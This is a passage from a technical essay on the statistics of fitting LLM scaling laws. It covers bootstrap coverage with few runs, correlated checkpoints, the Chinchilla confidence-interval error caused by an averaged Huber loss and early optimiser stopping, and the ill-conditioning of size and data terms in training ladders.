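In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) fitted the five-parameter law to many model families and found that three combinations of the parameters explained 99.49% of the variation in the fitted values. They suggest that scaling laws have fewer degrees of freedom than the formula implies, which would make p too high. But a five-parameter fit still absorbs five parameters' worth of noise, because the leverages add up to p even when some parameters nearly duplicate each other. The fit would absorb less noise only if the law were rewritten with three parameters.

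(A low p/n also does not guarantee that the runs can tell the parameters apart. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, found that 13 of 24 published designs failed a test for this.)

### Two worked examples

An interval's coverage, or how often it contains the true value, matters more than its width and can be calculated exactly in a simplified case. Suppose a law with p parameters is fitted to n runs and is linear near its best fit, the noise is Gaussian with the same variance in every run, and the bootstrap distribution is close to normal. The residual-bootstrap interval then extends about 1.96 × √(1 − p/n) estimated standard errors to each side. The correct multiplier comes from the t distribution with n − p degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal because the noise level is estimated.

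With 5 parameters and 240 runs, the interval extends 1.94 standard errors on each side of the estimate when it should extend 1.97, and it covers the true value 94.6% of the time. With 3 parameters and 7 runs, it extends 1.48 standard errors when it should extend 2.78, and it covers the true value only 79% of the time.

As with the nine-run ladder, the residuals are too small and the interval uses a normal quantile instead of a t quantile. This table shows the coverage after correcting either fault or both.

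| | p = 5, n = 240 | p = 3, n = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw residuals, normal quantile | 94.6% | 78.7% |
| Residuals corrected for 1 − p/n, normal quantile | 94.9% | 87.8% |
| Raw residuals, t quantile | 94.8% | 89.6% |
| Both repairs | 95.0% | 95.0% |

With seven data points, correcting the residuals first recovers 9.1 of the 16.3 missing percentage points, and then using the t quantile recovers the other 7.2. In the opposite order, the t quantile recovers 10.9 and the residual correction 5.4. The split depends on the order, but neither fault is negligible.

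The quantile problem has nothing to do with p/n as such. It depends on n − p, which is only 4 here. A regression with 300 coefficients and 700 observations has the same p/n of 0.43 but 400 degrees of freedom, and its residual-bootstrap intervals would cover about 86%. High-dimensional theory alone therefore understates the trouble with a seven-point curve. Barkeshli and colleagues' six-point curves have a p/n of 0.5 and three degrees of freedom, and a residual bootstrap on such a curve would cover about 74%. (Their bias-corrected wild bootstrap may do better or worse than that.)

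The pairs bootstrap has a different problem with seven points. There are 7⁷, or 823,543, equally likely ways to draw seven runs with replacement, and the number of distinct runs in a draw varies as follows:

| Distinct runs in the resample | Share of resamples |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 7.7% |
| 4 | 35.7% |
| 5 | 42.8% |
| 6 | 12.9% |
| 7 | 0.6% |

About 8% of resamples contain three or fewer distinct runs. If there are three and they fall along a flattening curve, a three-parameter power law can pass exactly through all of them, fitting the noise too. If there are one or two, infinitely many curves fit equally well, and the fitted curve depends on where the optimiser started. A 95% percentile interval cuts off the most extreme 5% of refits, so if the 8% of degenerate refits land far from the rest, they can set the ends of the interval. Another 36% of resamples have four distinct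 runs, which leaves one degree of freedom.

With 240 runs and five parameters, none of this happens. A resample holds about 150 distinct runs, and the chance of drawing five or fewer is effectively zero.

### What counts as an independent run

In the ratios above, n is the number of training runs. Many researchers fit more than one point from each run, measuring the loss at checkpoints saved during training. Li and colleagues report that Hoffmann and colleagues used up to 1,500 points from between 200 and 450 runs. Clark and colleagues used 26 points from each of 56 runs, or 1,456 in total. If n is instead the number of points, the p/n of the mixture-of-experts law falls from 0.07 to 0.003, and the problem seems to disappear.

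Choshen and colleagues took this practice furthest. They collected losses from 485 published models in more than 40 families, with 1.9 million recorded training steps, or about 3,900 per model. They used these losses to estimate more than 1,000 scaling laws, some for families of only three models. Three final losses cannot determine five parameters, so those fits depend on the checkpoints.

Laws fitted to checkpoints from most of each training curve predicted the largest model's loss more accurately than laws fitted only to the end of training. But for some model families, including the open families OPT and Pythia, the error exceeded 15% when the fit used every checkpoint and fell to between 4% and 10% when it left out the first 10 billion tokens of training. In tests by Li and colleagues, checkpoints sometimes made the fits more stable, but the effect depended on other choices in the fitting.

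A better forecast doesn't show that a run supplies thousands of independent observations. Choshen and colleagues report that the loss can change by up to 4% between random initialisations of the same model. If an unlucky initialisation leaves a run 2% above the curve at the end of training, the run was probably above the curve for much of training too. Many of its checkpoints would then reflect the same unlucky initialisation. For Chinchilla, 4% of the predicted loss is about 0.08, as large as the term for the model's finite size. Most runs will differ by less than this maximum, but the fit has to estimate the size term's parameters from differences between runs.

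A standard formula shows how much the repetition matters. If a run supplies m points whose errors have correlation ρ with each other, then for estimating that run's level they are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent points. Suppose ρ is 0.5, which is only a guess. The 26 points from one mixture-of-experts run would then be worth 1.9 independent ones, and the whole data set would be worth about 108, not 1,456. Anyone who bootstrapped the points one at a time would get an interval too narrow by a factor of 3.7. At ρ = 0.9 the factor would be 4.8. Either figure dwarfs the 4% that the same fit loses through p/n.

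The right value of n can differ between parameters of the same law. Checkpoints contain information about how loss falls with more data, because comparing a run's later losses with its earlier ones cancels any offset shared by the whole run. They contain much less information about how loss falls with model size, since every checkpoint in a run has the same model size. For the size exponent, n is therefore closer to the number of models than to the number of checkpoints.

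The natural fix is to resample whole runs, keeping each run's checkpoints together. This is sound, but it undoes the apparent reduction in p/n. Choshen and colleagues call five models "a safe bet" for a reliable prediction, and that may well be true for their purpose, which is a good point forecast. But if we count runs, five models and five parameters give a p/n of 1, and a bootstrap over five whole runs would usually include only three or four distinct models.

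Repeated seeds are a milder case. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* has two runs at each of 52 settings, and their random variation is independent. But if the formula is slightly wrong at some setting, both runs there miss the curve in the same direction, so the effective n is between 52 and 104. It is probably near 104, because the residuals are about as large as run-to-run variation alone would produce.

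Ding's curves show how shared conditions can hide an error completely. Each of the seven training sets contains all the smaller ones, and all seven models are evaluated on the same test set. If that test set happens to be hard, all seven errors rise equally. This raises the fitted floor but leaves the residuals unchanged, so a bootstrap of the seven points cannot detect it. Ding had another way to measure uncertainty, because many people repeated the same task. Even with the random seed fixed, the fitted exponent varied by about 14% between re-implementations because of choices such as how to encode categories or fill in missing values.

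A count of runs can also overstate the data available for a fit when each point summarizes several runs. In their experiments on random walks, Barkeshli and colleagues trained every model at 14 learning rates with three seeds each and kept the best result. Each point may summarize 42 runs, which makes it less noisy, but six such points still give only six observations for fitting the curve.

### How much comfort a wide interval gives

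A defender can add that the best-known fits use the pairs bootstrap, whose intervals are too wide when p/n is high, so they at least don't overstate the forecast's precision. For a very short ladder, the extra width may even offset another error. With three parameters and seven runs, the large-sample formula puts the pairs variance at about twice the true value, which makes the interval about 40% too wide. Using the normal quantile with only four degrees of freedom makes it about 30% too narrow, so the two errors almost cancel. This is luck, and the formula assumes a large sample and normally distributed inputs, so nobody should count on the errors canceling for seven chosen model sizes.

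When there are many runs per parameter, the pairs bootstrap overstates the variance only slightly, by about a tenth of a percent at a p/n of 0.02. This is too little to offset the overconfidence that arises if the runs share errors or the data contain several checkpoints from each run. The method substantially overstates the variance only when observations are independent and p/n is high, whereas pooling checkpoints makes p/n look low and violates independence.

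Some of the extra width is also an artifact of resampling. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* notes that its runs form a chosen grid of model sizes and training lengths, not a random sample. When a resample leaves out the largest models, the refit loses its only information about that end of the curve, and the bootstrap counts the loss as uncertainty. The paper calls its intervals conservative for this reason. With its 104 runs, four of them at the largest size, a resample omits that size less than 2% of the time. With seven runs, a resample omits the largest run 34% of the time, and the forecast then starts from a smaller range of model sizes than the developer trained.

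Analysts often discard unstable refits, which makes even the direction of the interval's error uncertain. Barkeshli and colleagues discard refits that fail. Li and colleagues note that Maor Ivgi and colleagues, who fitted laws to between five and eight runs, removed outlying solutions after bootstrapping. Both steps are understandable, since a failed optimisation reveals little about the noise in the training runs. But the refits that fail or give outlying solutions tend to come from the least informative resamples, which are the ones that make pairs intervals wide. After such trimming, the published nominal 95% interval could be too wide, too narrow or about right.

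A single bad run can be harder to deal with than any of this. Choshen and colleagues found that one bad model could make a scaling law inaccurate, and that adding a larger model sometimes made the forecast worse. They tried to identify such models by cross-validation, leaving out one model size at a time and checking how well the others predicted it. In 58% of cases, removing the model the others predicted worst hurt the real forecast more than removing any other. When there are few model sizes, a pairs bootstrap interval depends heavily on one or two such models, and the analyst has no reliable way to tell whether they improve the forecast or make it worse.

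## The Chinchilla interval: a bootstrap that failed for another reason

The first published bootstrap interval for the Chinchilla data was about 50 times narrower than the one a later team got from much of the same data, although judging by p/n alone, it should have been nearly right. This is the best-documented error in a scaling-law interval, and its cause is known, so it is a good test of whether high dimension explains wrong intervals in practice.

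### An interval 0.001 wide

Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to know how to split a compute budget between a larger model and more training data. Training takes about C = 6ND operations, so with C fixed, a larger N means a smaller D. Under the five-parameter law, the predicted loss is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At that point, making the model 1% larger lowers the loss by as much as the matching 1% cut in data raises it. Solving for N shows that the best model size grows in proportion to C^a, where

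a = β/(α + β)

If a is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for a model ten times larger and ten times as much data. If a is 0.454, it calls for a model about 8 times larger and 12 times as much data.

Hoffmann and colleagues reported a = 0.46, with an 80% interval from 0.454 to 0.455. Even without the underlying data, a reader could have noticed that this interval excludes its own estimate. (Rounding doesn't explain it, since the unrounded exponents give 0.4565.)

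The interval also conflicts with two other estimates in the same paper. Reading the best model size off the training curves gave 0.50, with an interval from 0.488 to 0.502. Comparing models trained with equal compute gave 0.49, with an interval from 0.462 to 0.534. The interval from the five-parameter law overlaps neither, and is 14 times narrower than the first and 72 times narrower than the second. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the lower estimate to curvature in the data and to the Huber loss, which gave less weight to low-compute runs.

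### The reanalysis

Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original losses, so they recovered them from a chart in the paper's PDF. The position of each point gave the run's model size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and dropped five that had very little training data for their model size and whose losses the formula could not fit.

Their 4,000 refits gave a standard error of 0.018 for a. An 80% interval extends 1.28 standard errors to each side, so its width is 0.046, which they rounded to 0.05, about 50 times the published width. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval 50 times narrower would need 50², or 2,500, times as many runs. That means 600,000 runs instead of 240 (or about 510,000 with the unrounded width). Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

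The fitted values had changed as well:

| | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| a = β/(α + β) | 0.457 | 0.513 (0.018) |
| Best tokens per parameter near Chinchilla's size | about 70 | about 20 |

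E and β each differ by about four standard errors, while the differences in A, B and α are within sampling error. The unrounded values come from comments in the original paper's source file. The paper's main text rounds β to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. But even the unrounded values fit the recovered runs significantly worse than the new values do.

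The two fits give quite different optimal model sizes and token counts for the same compute. At the compute budget of Gopher, DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, the original fit gives an optimum of about 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, while the refit gives about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues considered 40 to 70 billion parameters reasonable and built Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, close to the refitted optimum.

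The mistake would have had little effect at this scale. According to the refitted law, the 40-billion-parameter model's final loss would have been only about 0.003 higher, equivalent to losing about 11% of the compute. The loss forecast depends more on which fit is used. For Chinchilla itself, the original values predict a loss of 1.92 and the refitted values predict 1.97, a difference of about a third of the refitted law's excess loss.

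Other researchers had already used the original values. Besiroglu and colleagues list work on the cost of serving models to users, on the carbon footprint of training, and on the compute needed for AI to replace human researchers, the last by their own organisation, Epoch AI. They warn that many of these results may need revising.

Because the reanalysis relied on a chart, errors in reading it could have widened the interval or shifted the estimates. Shape of Code's *Chinchilla scaling a replication using the pdf* (2024) corrected a mistake in how the team had read the model-size axis. The correction raised A from 514 in the first version of the reanalysis to 548.5, but left E and both exponents unchanged to two decimal places. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the model sizes in the original paper are also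 ambiguous, by up to 15.2%. They reran the 4,000 refits with three versions of the sizes. None of the five parameters changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter.

### Why the refits barely moved

After the first version of the reanalysis appeared, Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the lead authors of the original paper, explained what had gone wrong. The failure had five steps:

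1. The fit was supposed to minimise the sum of the runs' Huber losses, but the team's code minimised their average. The average is just the sum divided by the number of runs, so both are lowest at the same parameter values. On paper, the change is harmless.
2. In practice, averaging gives the optimiser much smaller numbers to work with. With the Huber threshold at 0.001, a run that misses the curve by 1% contributes about 0.00001. If 240 runs all miss by that much, the sum is about 0.0023 and the average is still about 0.00001.
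3. An optimiser needs a rule for when to stop. In SciPy, a widely used Python library, the default settings stop this one (L-BFGS-B) when a step lowers such a small objective by less than about 2 × 10⁻⁹. For the sum, that means an improvement of about one part in a million. For the average, it means about one part in 4,000, so the search ends much sooner. A second default rule stops the search when the objective's slope is nearly flat, and averaging makes every slope 240 times flatter.
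4. Near the best fit, large changes in the five parameters can improve the fit very little. The optimiser therefore stopped while the parameters were still some way from their best values, which is why the original estimates fit poorly.
5. The same thing happened in the bootstrap. Each resample has its own best fit, and the optimiser should have moved to it. Instead it stopped close to where it started, so every refit gave nearly the same value of a.

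The spread of the refits therefore mostly reflected how far the optimiser moved before stopping. It showed very little about how much a different set of training runs would have changed the estimate.

Hoffmann and colleagues drew only 80% of the data for each refit, but that cannot account for the size of the error. If they drew without replacement, each sample contained most of the runs in the full data set, and the refits should have varied about half as much as they would across truly new data sets. That would explain a factor of two and leave a factor of about 25 unexplained.

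### A second recovery of the data

In June 2026, Sun and Xiao repeated the exercise in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, using a different chart from the same paper. Their software reads each marker's coordinates directly from the PDF's drawing instructions. This chart shows loss on an axis instead of as a colour, so they could read the losses more precisely. They recovered 115 runs, refitted the law, and got a ≈ 0.50 with an interval about 0.045 wide.

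This makes it unlikely that imprecise chart reading produced the wide interval. But the near-identical widths are partly a coincidence. Sun and Xiao's interval comes from fewer than half as many runs, so it should have been about 1.4 times wider, all else being equal.

They could also reproduce the narrow interval by starting each refit from the solution for the full data set, a common time-saving method called a warm start. This explanation seems at first to differ from Borgeaud's, because it attributes the narrow interval to where the refits began rather than when they stopped. It also seems to cast doubt on the reanalysis, since Besiroglu and colleagues skipped the grid of starting points in their own bootstrap.

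The two accounts are compatible if the interval is too narrow only when the refits share a starting point and the optimiser stops early. An optimiser that runs to the minimum will normally find the same one from any nearby start, so a warm start does no harm. Besiroglu and colleagues ran a related optimiser, BFGS, to convergence and found that it got very close to the minimum without the grid. If an optimiser stopped early from widely scattered starting points, the refits would be scattered too, and the interval could be too wide. Sun and Xiao mention only the starting point, but their warm-started refits probably stopped early as well.

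Without the grid, a single search can miss a resample's best minimum if it lies far from the starting point, and the interval will then be somewhat too narrow. Sun and Xiao's independent refits gave an interval of similar width, so this probably had little effect here.

### What the case shows about dimension

The Chinchilla interval did not fail because there were too many parameters for the number of runs. At a p/n of 0.02 or less, that ratio can explain an error of about 1% in the interval's width, but this interval was too narrow by a factor of 50. As p/n rises towards 1, the pairs bootstrap also tends to produce intervals that are too wide, not too narrow.

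More runs would not have helped either, and could have made things worse. As the number of runs grows, the best fits to different resamples move closer together, so moving from the starting point improves each refit less and the optimiser is more likely to stop immediately. By contrast, when the bootstrap fails for the reason described in the high-dimensional theory, adding runs while keeping the same formula fixes the problem.

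This is only one case, and it does not rule out problems from a high p/n in short ladders of six or seven runs, where the optimiser can also fail. The number of parameters can also matter indirectly, since each extra one gives the optimiser another direction to search. But when a fit to hundreds of runs gives an implausible interval, it makes sense to check the fitting software before blaming the number of parameters.

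The conditions that led to this failure are still common. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) minimise an averaged Huber loss with SciPy's default L-BFGS-B settings, which they describe as common practice. They find that the resulting fits can be much worse than the best one.

The correct interval is also much wider than the original. At budgets of 10^26 operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues' fit is consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

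### What to check in a reported bootstrap

Most of these checks need only the paper, and the rest need its code and data.

- Does the interval contain the paper's own estimate, and does it overlap with estimates from other methods? The Chinchilla interval failed both tests on the page where it appeared.
- How many runs would it take to get an interval this narrow? If a rough calculation gives hundreds of thousands and the team trained hundreds, something is wrong.
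- What did each refit minimise, and when did it stop? Tightening the stopping rule a hundredfold, or switching from an average to a sum, should leave the interval almost unchanged.
- Where did each refit start? *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) is a good model here. It reports 200 resamples, each refitted from scratch with eight restarts for most formulas, and states that it discards restarts that fail to converge. If a paper used warm starts, rerunning a few dozen resamples from several different starting points will show whether they mattered.
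- Do the refits move? A plot of the refitted parameters should show a cloud. If nearly all of them sit on top of the starting values, the optimiser has probably done nothing.
- What did the authors resample, and how much of it? Redrawing checkpoints as if they were separate runs makes an interval too narrow, and so does drawing 80% of the runs without replacement and leaving the spread uncorrected.
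- What level is the interval? An 80% interval is only about two thirds as wide as a 95% interval from the same refits, so comparing one with the other can make a forecast look more precise than it is.
- Does the paper give enough digits to reproduce its own forecast? With exponents applied to billions of parameters and trillions of tokens, two decimal places are too few.

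## Can the runs tell the parameters apart?

The optimiser behind the Chinchilla interval stopped early because large changes in the five parameters barely changed the quality of the fit. Better software will reach the minimum, but the quality of the fit will still change almost as little around it. A fit is ill-conditioned when very different parameter values match the data almost equally well. The ratio p/n does not measure this, since five parameters can be too many even for several hundred runs if the runs are badly placed.

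### Runs that share one ratio

Developers often train every model in a ladder on the same number of tokens per parameter, commonly about 20. Then D = kN, with k fixed, and the data term B/D^β becomes Bk^(−β)/N^β. Both terms of the law shrink as powers of N, at nearly the same rate because α and β are usually close.

With Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted values and k = 20, the data term is 1.04 times the size term for a 100-million-parameter model and 0.96 times the size term for a 10-billion-parameter model. Each run gives the sum of the two terms and very little information about how to split it.

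The table below compares the refitted law with an altered version in which A is half as large, B is about 50% larger, and E and the exponents are the same. The changes to A and B are chosen so that both versions predict the same loss for a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Model size | Tokens per parameter | Loss, refitted law | Loss, altered law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
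| 100 million | 20 | 3.439 | 3.455 | +0.5% |
| 1 billion | 20 | 2.530 | 2.530 | 0.0% |
| 10 billion | 20 | 2.131 | 2.127 | −0.2% |
| 100 billion | 20 | 1.955 | 1.952 | −0.1% |
| 1 billion | 2 | 3.000 | 3.236 | +7.9% |
| 1 billion | 200 | 2.328 | 2.226 | −4.4% |

At 20 tokens per parameter the two laws never differ by more than 0.5%, and adjusting E and the exponents could remove most of that difference. Random initialisation alone can change a loss by up to 4%, so one could hardly tell the laws apart using a ladder of runs at this ratio. At other ratios the laws differ by several per cent.

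Kricheli and colleagues work out what such a ladder does determine. If α and β are equal, the law at a fixed ratio simplifies to

L = (A + Bk^(−α))/N^α + E

The runs determine the combined coefficient A + Bk^(−α) well, but every pair of A and B that gives the same value fits equally well. If the exponents differ slightly, the runs can in principle separate A from B, but only barely.

The condition number measures how hard the separation is. Suppose an analyst shifts the parameters by a small fixed distance in some direction and adds up the squared changes in the predicted losses of all the runs. The condition number is the largest total that any direction gives, divided by the smallest. Its square root is the ratio between the standard errors in the worst-determined and best-determined directions. For A and B at a single ratio, it depends on the gap between the exponents as follows:

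1. Raising A by one unit raises a run's predicted loss by 1/N^α. Raising B by one unit raises it by k^(−β)/N^β.
2. Dividing the effect of B by the effect of A gives k^(−β) × N^(α−β).
3. If α = β, this is the same number for every run, so a change in A can cancel a change in B exactly.
4. If the exponents differ by a small gap, the number varies across the ladder by an amount proportional to the gap. The best cancellation then leaves a change in the predictions that is also proportional to the gap.
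5. The condition number has the square of that leftover change in its denominator, so it grows as 1/gap².

The gap between Hoffmann and colleagues' rounded exponents is 0.06, so 1/gap² is about 280. The actual condition number also depends on the model sizes, and it was between 1,000 and 10,000 for the 14 sizes Kricheli and colleagues trained. The worst-determined combination of A and B therefore has a standard error 30 to 100 times that of the best-determined one. Besiroglu and colleagues' exponents are only 0.018 apart, which makes 1/gap² eleven times as large as it is for Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents.

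The fit must also estimate the exponents, and this makes matters worse. In numerical calculations at a gap of 0.06, the least-squares interval for A was about 10,000 times as wide as the one for the combined coefficient. (The proven result is much weaker. It guarantees that the ratio of the widths grows at least as fast as 1/gap, but the guaranteed minimum at this gap is only 0.16.)

Adding runs at the same ratio is an inefficient fix. Repeating the whole ladder of runs leaves the condition number unchanged and shrinks every standard error by the same factor, so cutting any one of them to a hundredth of its size would take 10,000 times as many runs.

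The parameters are hardest to tell apart when every run is compute-optimal. Such runs satisfy αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so the terms A/N^α and B/D^β stay in the same proportion at every scale, even if the exponents are far apart. Kricheli and colleagues prove that runs on any curve where this proportion is fixed cannot separate A from B, even if the ratio of tokens to parameters differs from run to run. Pilot runs chosen to be compute-optimal under the law are therefore the least able to determine its parameters.

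### Screening published ladders

Kricheli and colleagues also give a test that needs only the planned ratios and a rough value of β. The test uses the value of k^(−β) for each ratio k. The ladder passes if the variance of these values is at least (1 + m)²/100, where m is the mean of their squares and 100 is the chosen limit on the condition number. With β = 0.28, a ladder with ratios of 20 and 400 passes because its variance is 0.0151 and the threshold is 0.0123, but one with ratios of 20 and 100 fails because its variance is 0.0061 and the threshold is 0.0128.

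From 206 candidate designs, they found 24 that had enough detail to reconstruct and supported a law in both N and D. Eleven passed and 13 failed. Hoffmann and colleagues' ladder runs from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter and has more than five times the required variance. The ladder for OLMo, a family of open models, uses ratios of 20, 40, 100 and 200 and has about half the required variance. DataDecide, a suite of models trained at 100 tokens per parameter, has no variance. The DataDecide paper reports that eight versions of a scaling law failed to beat a simple baseline that used models of a single size.

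Most of the ladders that fail this test miss the limit by less than a factor of four. Kricheli and colleagues describe a fit in that range as usable, though the split between size and data is weakly determined. The test is approximate. On their own model sizes, ratios of 20 and 100 have an exact condition number of 80, which is within the limit.

The condition number also depends on how the analyst writes the law. Replacing A and B with a reference model size and a reference amount of data raises it from 27 to 27,186 for ratios of 20 and 400, although the curve and all its forecasts stay the same. A high condition number is a reason to examine a forecast, but a poor guide to how wrong the forecast is. Runs that pass the check can still leave parameters imprecise. The Chinchilla runs pass easily, yet the standard error of B in Besiroglu and colleagues' refit is 62% of its value.

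### Do varied ratios give better forecasts?

Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 language models with 5 million to 77 million parameters on five text collections. A narrow design used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. A varied design combined ten model sizes with 12 amounts of data, giving ratios up to about 55 tokens per parameter. The researchers fitted four scaling laws to the runs from each design and predicted the losses of held-out runs.

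The varied design predicted better than the narrow design in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons. Its average error on the held-out runs was 0.156, compared with 0.237 for the narrow design. But the narrow design fitted the training runs more closely, so a close fit to the training runs is no evidence that the law will hold at other ratios.

The 97.3% figure is less conclusive than it sounds. The 1,500 comparisons consist of 50 combinations of text collection, scaling law and number of passes through the data, each refitted with 30 random optimiser seeds. They all reuse one training run per setting, so they show that the result holds across optimiser seeds, but not whether it would hold if someone retrained the models. On average over seeds, the varied design won in 49 of the 50 combinations. The choice of held-out runs also favoured this design. It won 98.7% of comparisons on runs outside the narrow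 design's range of shapes, but 72.1% on runs that continued that range.

Comparisons with equal numbers of runs gave weaker results. For the five-parameter law, the varied design won 68.5% of them when the narrow design failed the screening test, and only about half on two specialised text collections. On losses from public model releases, it won 47% in the five releases with fully trained runs and 50% in all ten. Kricheli and colleagues also found that the difference in parameter variance could not by itself explain the wins in the equal-size comparisons. The mathematical result about a single ratio is secure, but there is good evidence that varying the ratio helps in practice only for very small models.

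The choice of ladder can still change a training decision a great deal. On Wikipedia text, the narrow design implied that the best model size grows as C^0.36, and the varied design implied C^0.68. For a hundredfold increase in compute, that is a model 5 times larger or 23 times larger. (The varied fit also put the irreducible loss at zero, the lowest value allowed, so it is hardly a trustworthy guide either.)

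### Equally good fits on four real ladders

Mlodozeniec and Frei studied the same flatness by measuring how far forecasts can differ between fits that match a ladder equally well, whatever the cause. They used 123 runs recovered from the Chinchilla paper's charts, 133 from Meta's Llama 3 report, 81 from an open suite called Delphi, and 149 from Apple. With five parameters, p/n is between 0.03 and 0.06 for these datasets, so the high-dimensional theory predicts little trouble.

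They started the standard optimiser from 3,125 points on each ladder. The best fits it found had fitting losses between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. More starting points usually helped, but on the Llama 3 runs the optimiser found a better fit from a grid of 32 starting points than from the grid of 3,125.

The shortfall can be measured only against the best possible fit, and an ordinary optimiser cannot establish how good that is. Mlodozeniec and Frei used branch and bound, a search method that rules out whole regions of parameter values. They rewrote the law so that raising any parameter never lowers the predicted loss of any run. Within a box of parameter values, each run's predicted loss is then lowest when every parameter is at its minimum and highest when every parameter is at its maximum.

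Suppose the predictions for one run range from 2.6 to 2.8 within a box of parameter values, and the run's observed loss is 2.5. Every fit in the box is then off by at least 4% on that run. Adding up these minimum errors over all the runs gives a lower bound on the fitting loss anywhere in the box. If this bound is higher than the fitting loss of the best fit so far, the algorithm discards the box. Otherwise it can split the box in half and repeat, until no remaining box could improve on the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance.

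For each ladder, they then searched for fits at least as good as the standard one and recorded the highest and lowest forecasts at 300 times the largest training compute. The compute required to reach the same loss differed between the two extreme curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder. The search was local, so the true ranges could be wider.

The disagreement looks larger in compute than in loss. At 300 times the largest of these training budgets, the refitted Chinchilla law predicts that 14 times more compute lowers the loss by about 1.8%, and 146 times more lowers it by about 2.8%. A developer who only wants to know the loss might accept that error, but one who wants to know how much compute a particular loss requires could not.

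Mlodozeniec and Frei also built an artificial example designed to have several good fits. They generated ten losses with 2% noise from a power law whose slope changes partway, then fitted an ordinary three-parameter power law with a floor. Two fits, both certified to be within 1% of the best possible fitting loss, differed by a factor of 74.6 in compute at 300 times the training range.

### What an envelope means

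An envelope is the range of forecasts from all fits within a chosen tolerance of the best one. Unlike a confidence interval, it has no probability attached. Ordinary least squares provides a way to convert between the two.

Suppose an analyst forces the forecast to be z standard errors away from its best value and adjusts all the parameters to fit the runs as well as possible under that constraint. In a linear model, the sum of squared errors rises by z² times the estimated noise variance. That estimate is the minimum sum of squares divided by n − p, so the relative increase is

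z²/(n − p)

With five parameters and 40 runs, an ordinary 95% interval for a single forecast extends 2.03 standard errors to each side. At the ends of the interval, the fit's squared error is 2.03²/35, or about 12%, above the minimum. Finding fits only 1% above the minimum that give different forecasts is therefore normal, and it is uninformative unless we know how much the forecasts differ.

| Fit | p | n | Extra squared error at the ends of a 95% interval | Confidence level of a 1% envelope |
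|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial example | 3 | 10 | 80% | 20% |
| Forty runs | 5 | 40 | 12% | 44% |
| Delphi ladder | 5 | 81 | 5% | 61% |
| Apple ladder | 5 | 149 | 3% | 77% |

The same 1% tolerance thus corresponds to very different levels of confidence. By this conversion, a fit 2% above the minimum on one of the four real ladders lies between 1.2 and 1.7 standard errors from the best forecast, which is within ordinary statistical uncertainty. A fit 180% above the minimum lies at least 12 standard errors away. An envelope that includes every fit at least that good mostly reflects how poorly the optimiser did. The factors of 14 to 146 mix optimisation error with real ambiguity, as Mlodozeniec and Frei acknowledge, so they are not error ranges for the forecasts.

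These conversions are only approximate for the Huber objective. At its usual threshold, it behaves much like a sum of absolute errors, so it rises by a different proportion. For five parameters and 40 runs, a rough large-sample calculation with absolute errors and normal noise gives an increase of about 8% instead of 12%. The law is also nonlinear, and a 180% increase is far too large for a linear approximation to be reliable.

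In the artificial example, an envelope at 1% corresponds to only about 20% confidence, so a proper 95% interval should be wider. Even certified bounds can miss the true loss. At 300 times the training range, the envelope of losses runs from 0.120 to 0.239, but the formula that generated the data gives about 0.045. The bounds miss because the fitted law has the wrong shape, and certification covers only laws of that shape.

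### Stable forecasts from uncertain parameters

A forecaster rarely needs the values of A and B themselves. Uncertainty in them does no harm if the changes that can't be detected from the ladder also leave the forecast unchanged. In the earlier table, halving A and raising B barely changes the forecast for a model of 100 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, because the errors in the two terms cancel, as they do on the ladder. For a model at 200 tokens per parameter, the errors no longer cancel, and the forecast shifts by 4.4%.

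A developer who plans one larger model with the same ratio of data to model size as the ladder can often ignore the split between size and data. But the choice between a larger model and more data depends on that split.

Ill-conditioning alone does not make the bootstrap wrong. In a linear least-squares fit, the residual bootstrap understates the variance of every forecast by the same factor, 1 − p/n, however hard the parameters are to separate. With five parameters and 100 runs, its intervals are about 2.5% too narrow at every ratio. At the ladder's own ratio, the refitted values of A and B scatter widely, but their effects on the forecast offset each other, so the interval is narrow. At a very different ratio, the effects no longer offset each other, so the interval is wide. Both widths are roughly right, and the wide one reflects how little information the ladder contains about that forecast.

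This works only if each refit's forecast is computed from that refit's own five values. Separate intervals for A and B don't show how the two vary together, so combining the low end of one with the low end of the other gives a forecast that probably none of the refits would have produced.

More can go wrong in the actual nonlinear fit. An optimiser that stops early hides the scatter, as it did with the Chinchilla data. Limits on the parameters can hide it too. If many refits push the floor to zero and stop there, the end of the interval depends on a limit the analyst chose. When two quite different fits match the data almost equally well, small changes in the data can decide which one fits better. Refits that all start near one may never find the other, in which case the interval won't reflect it.

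The pairs bootstrap has a further weakness when a few runs supply most of the variation. In a ladder with 18 runs at 20 tokens per parameter and two at 400, about 12% of resamples contain neither of the runs at 400. Refits to those resamples use data at only one ratio, so they can barely separate A from B. There are more than enough of these refits to determine the ends of a 95% interval for a forecast at another ratio. With ten runs at each ratio, the chance of losing either group is about two in a million.

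### Better ladders and simpler laws

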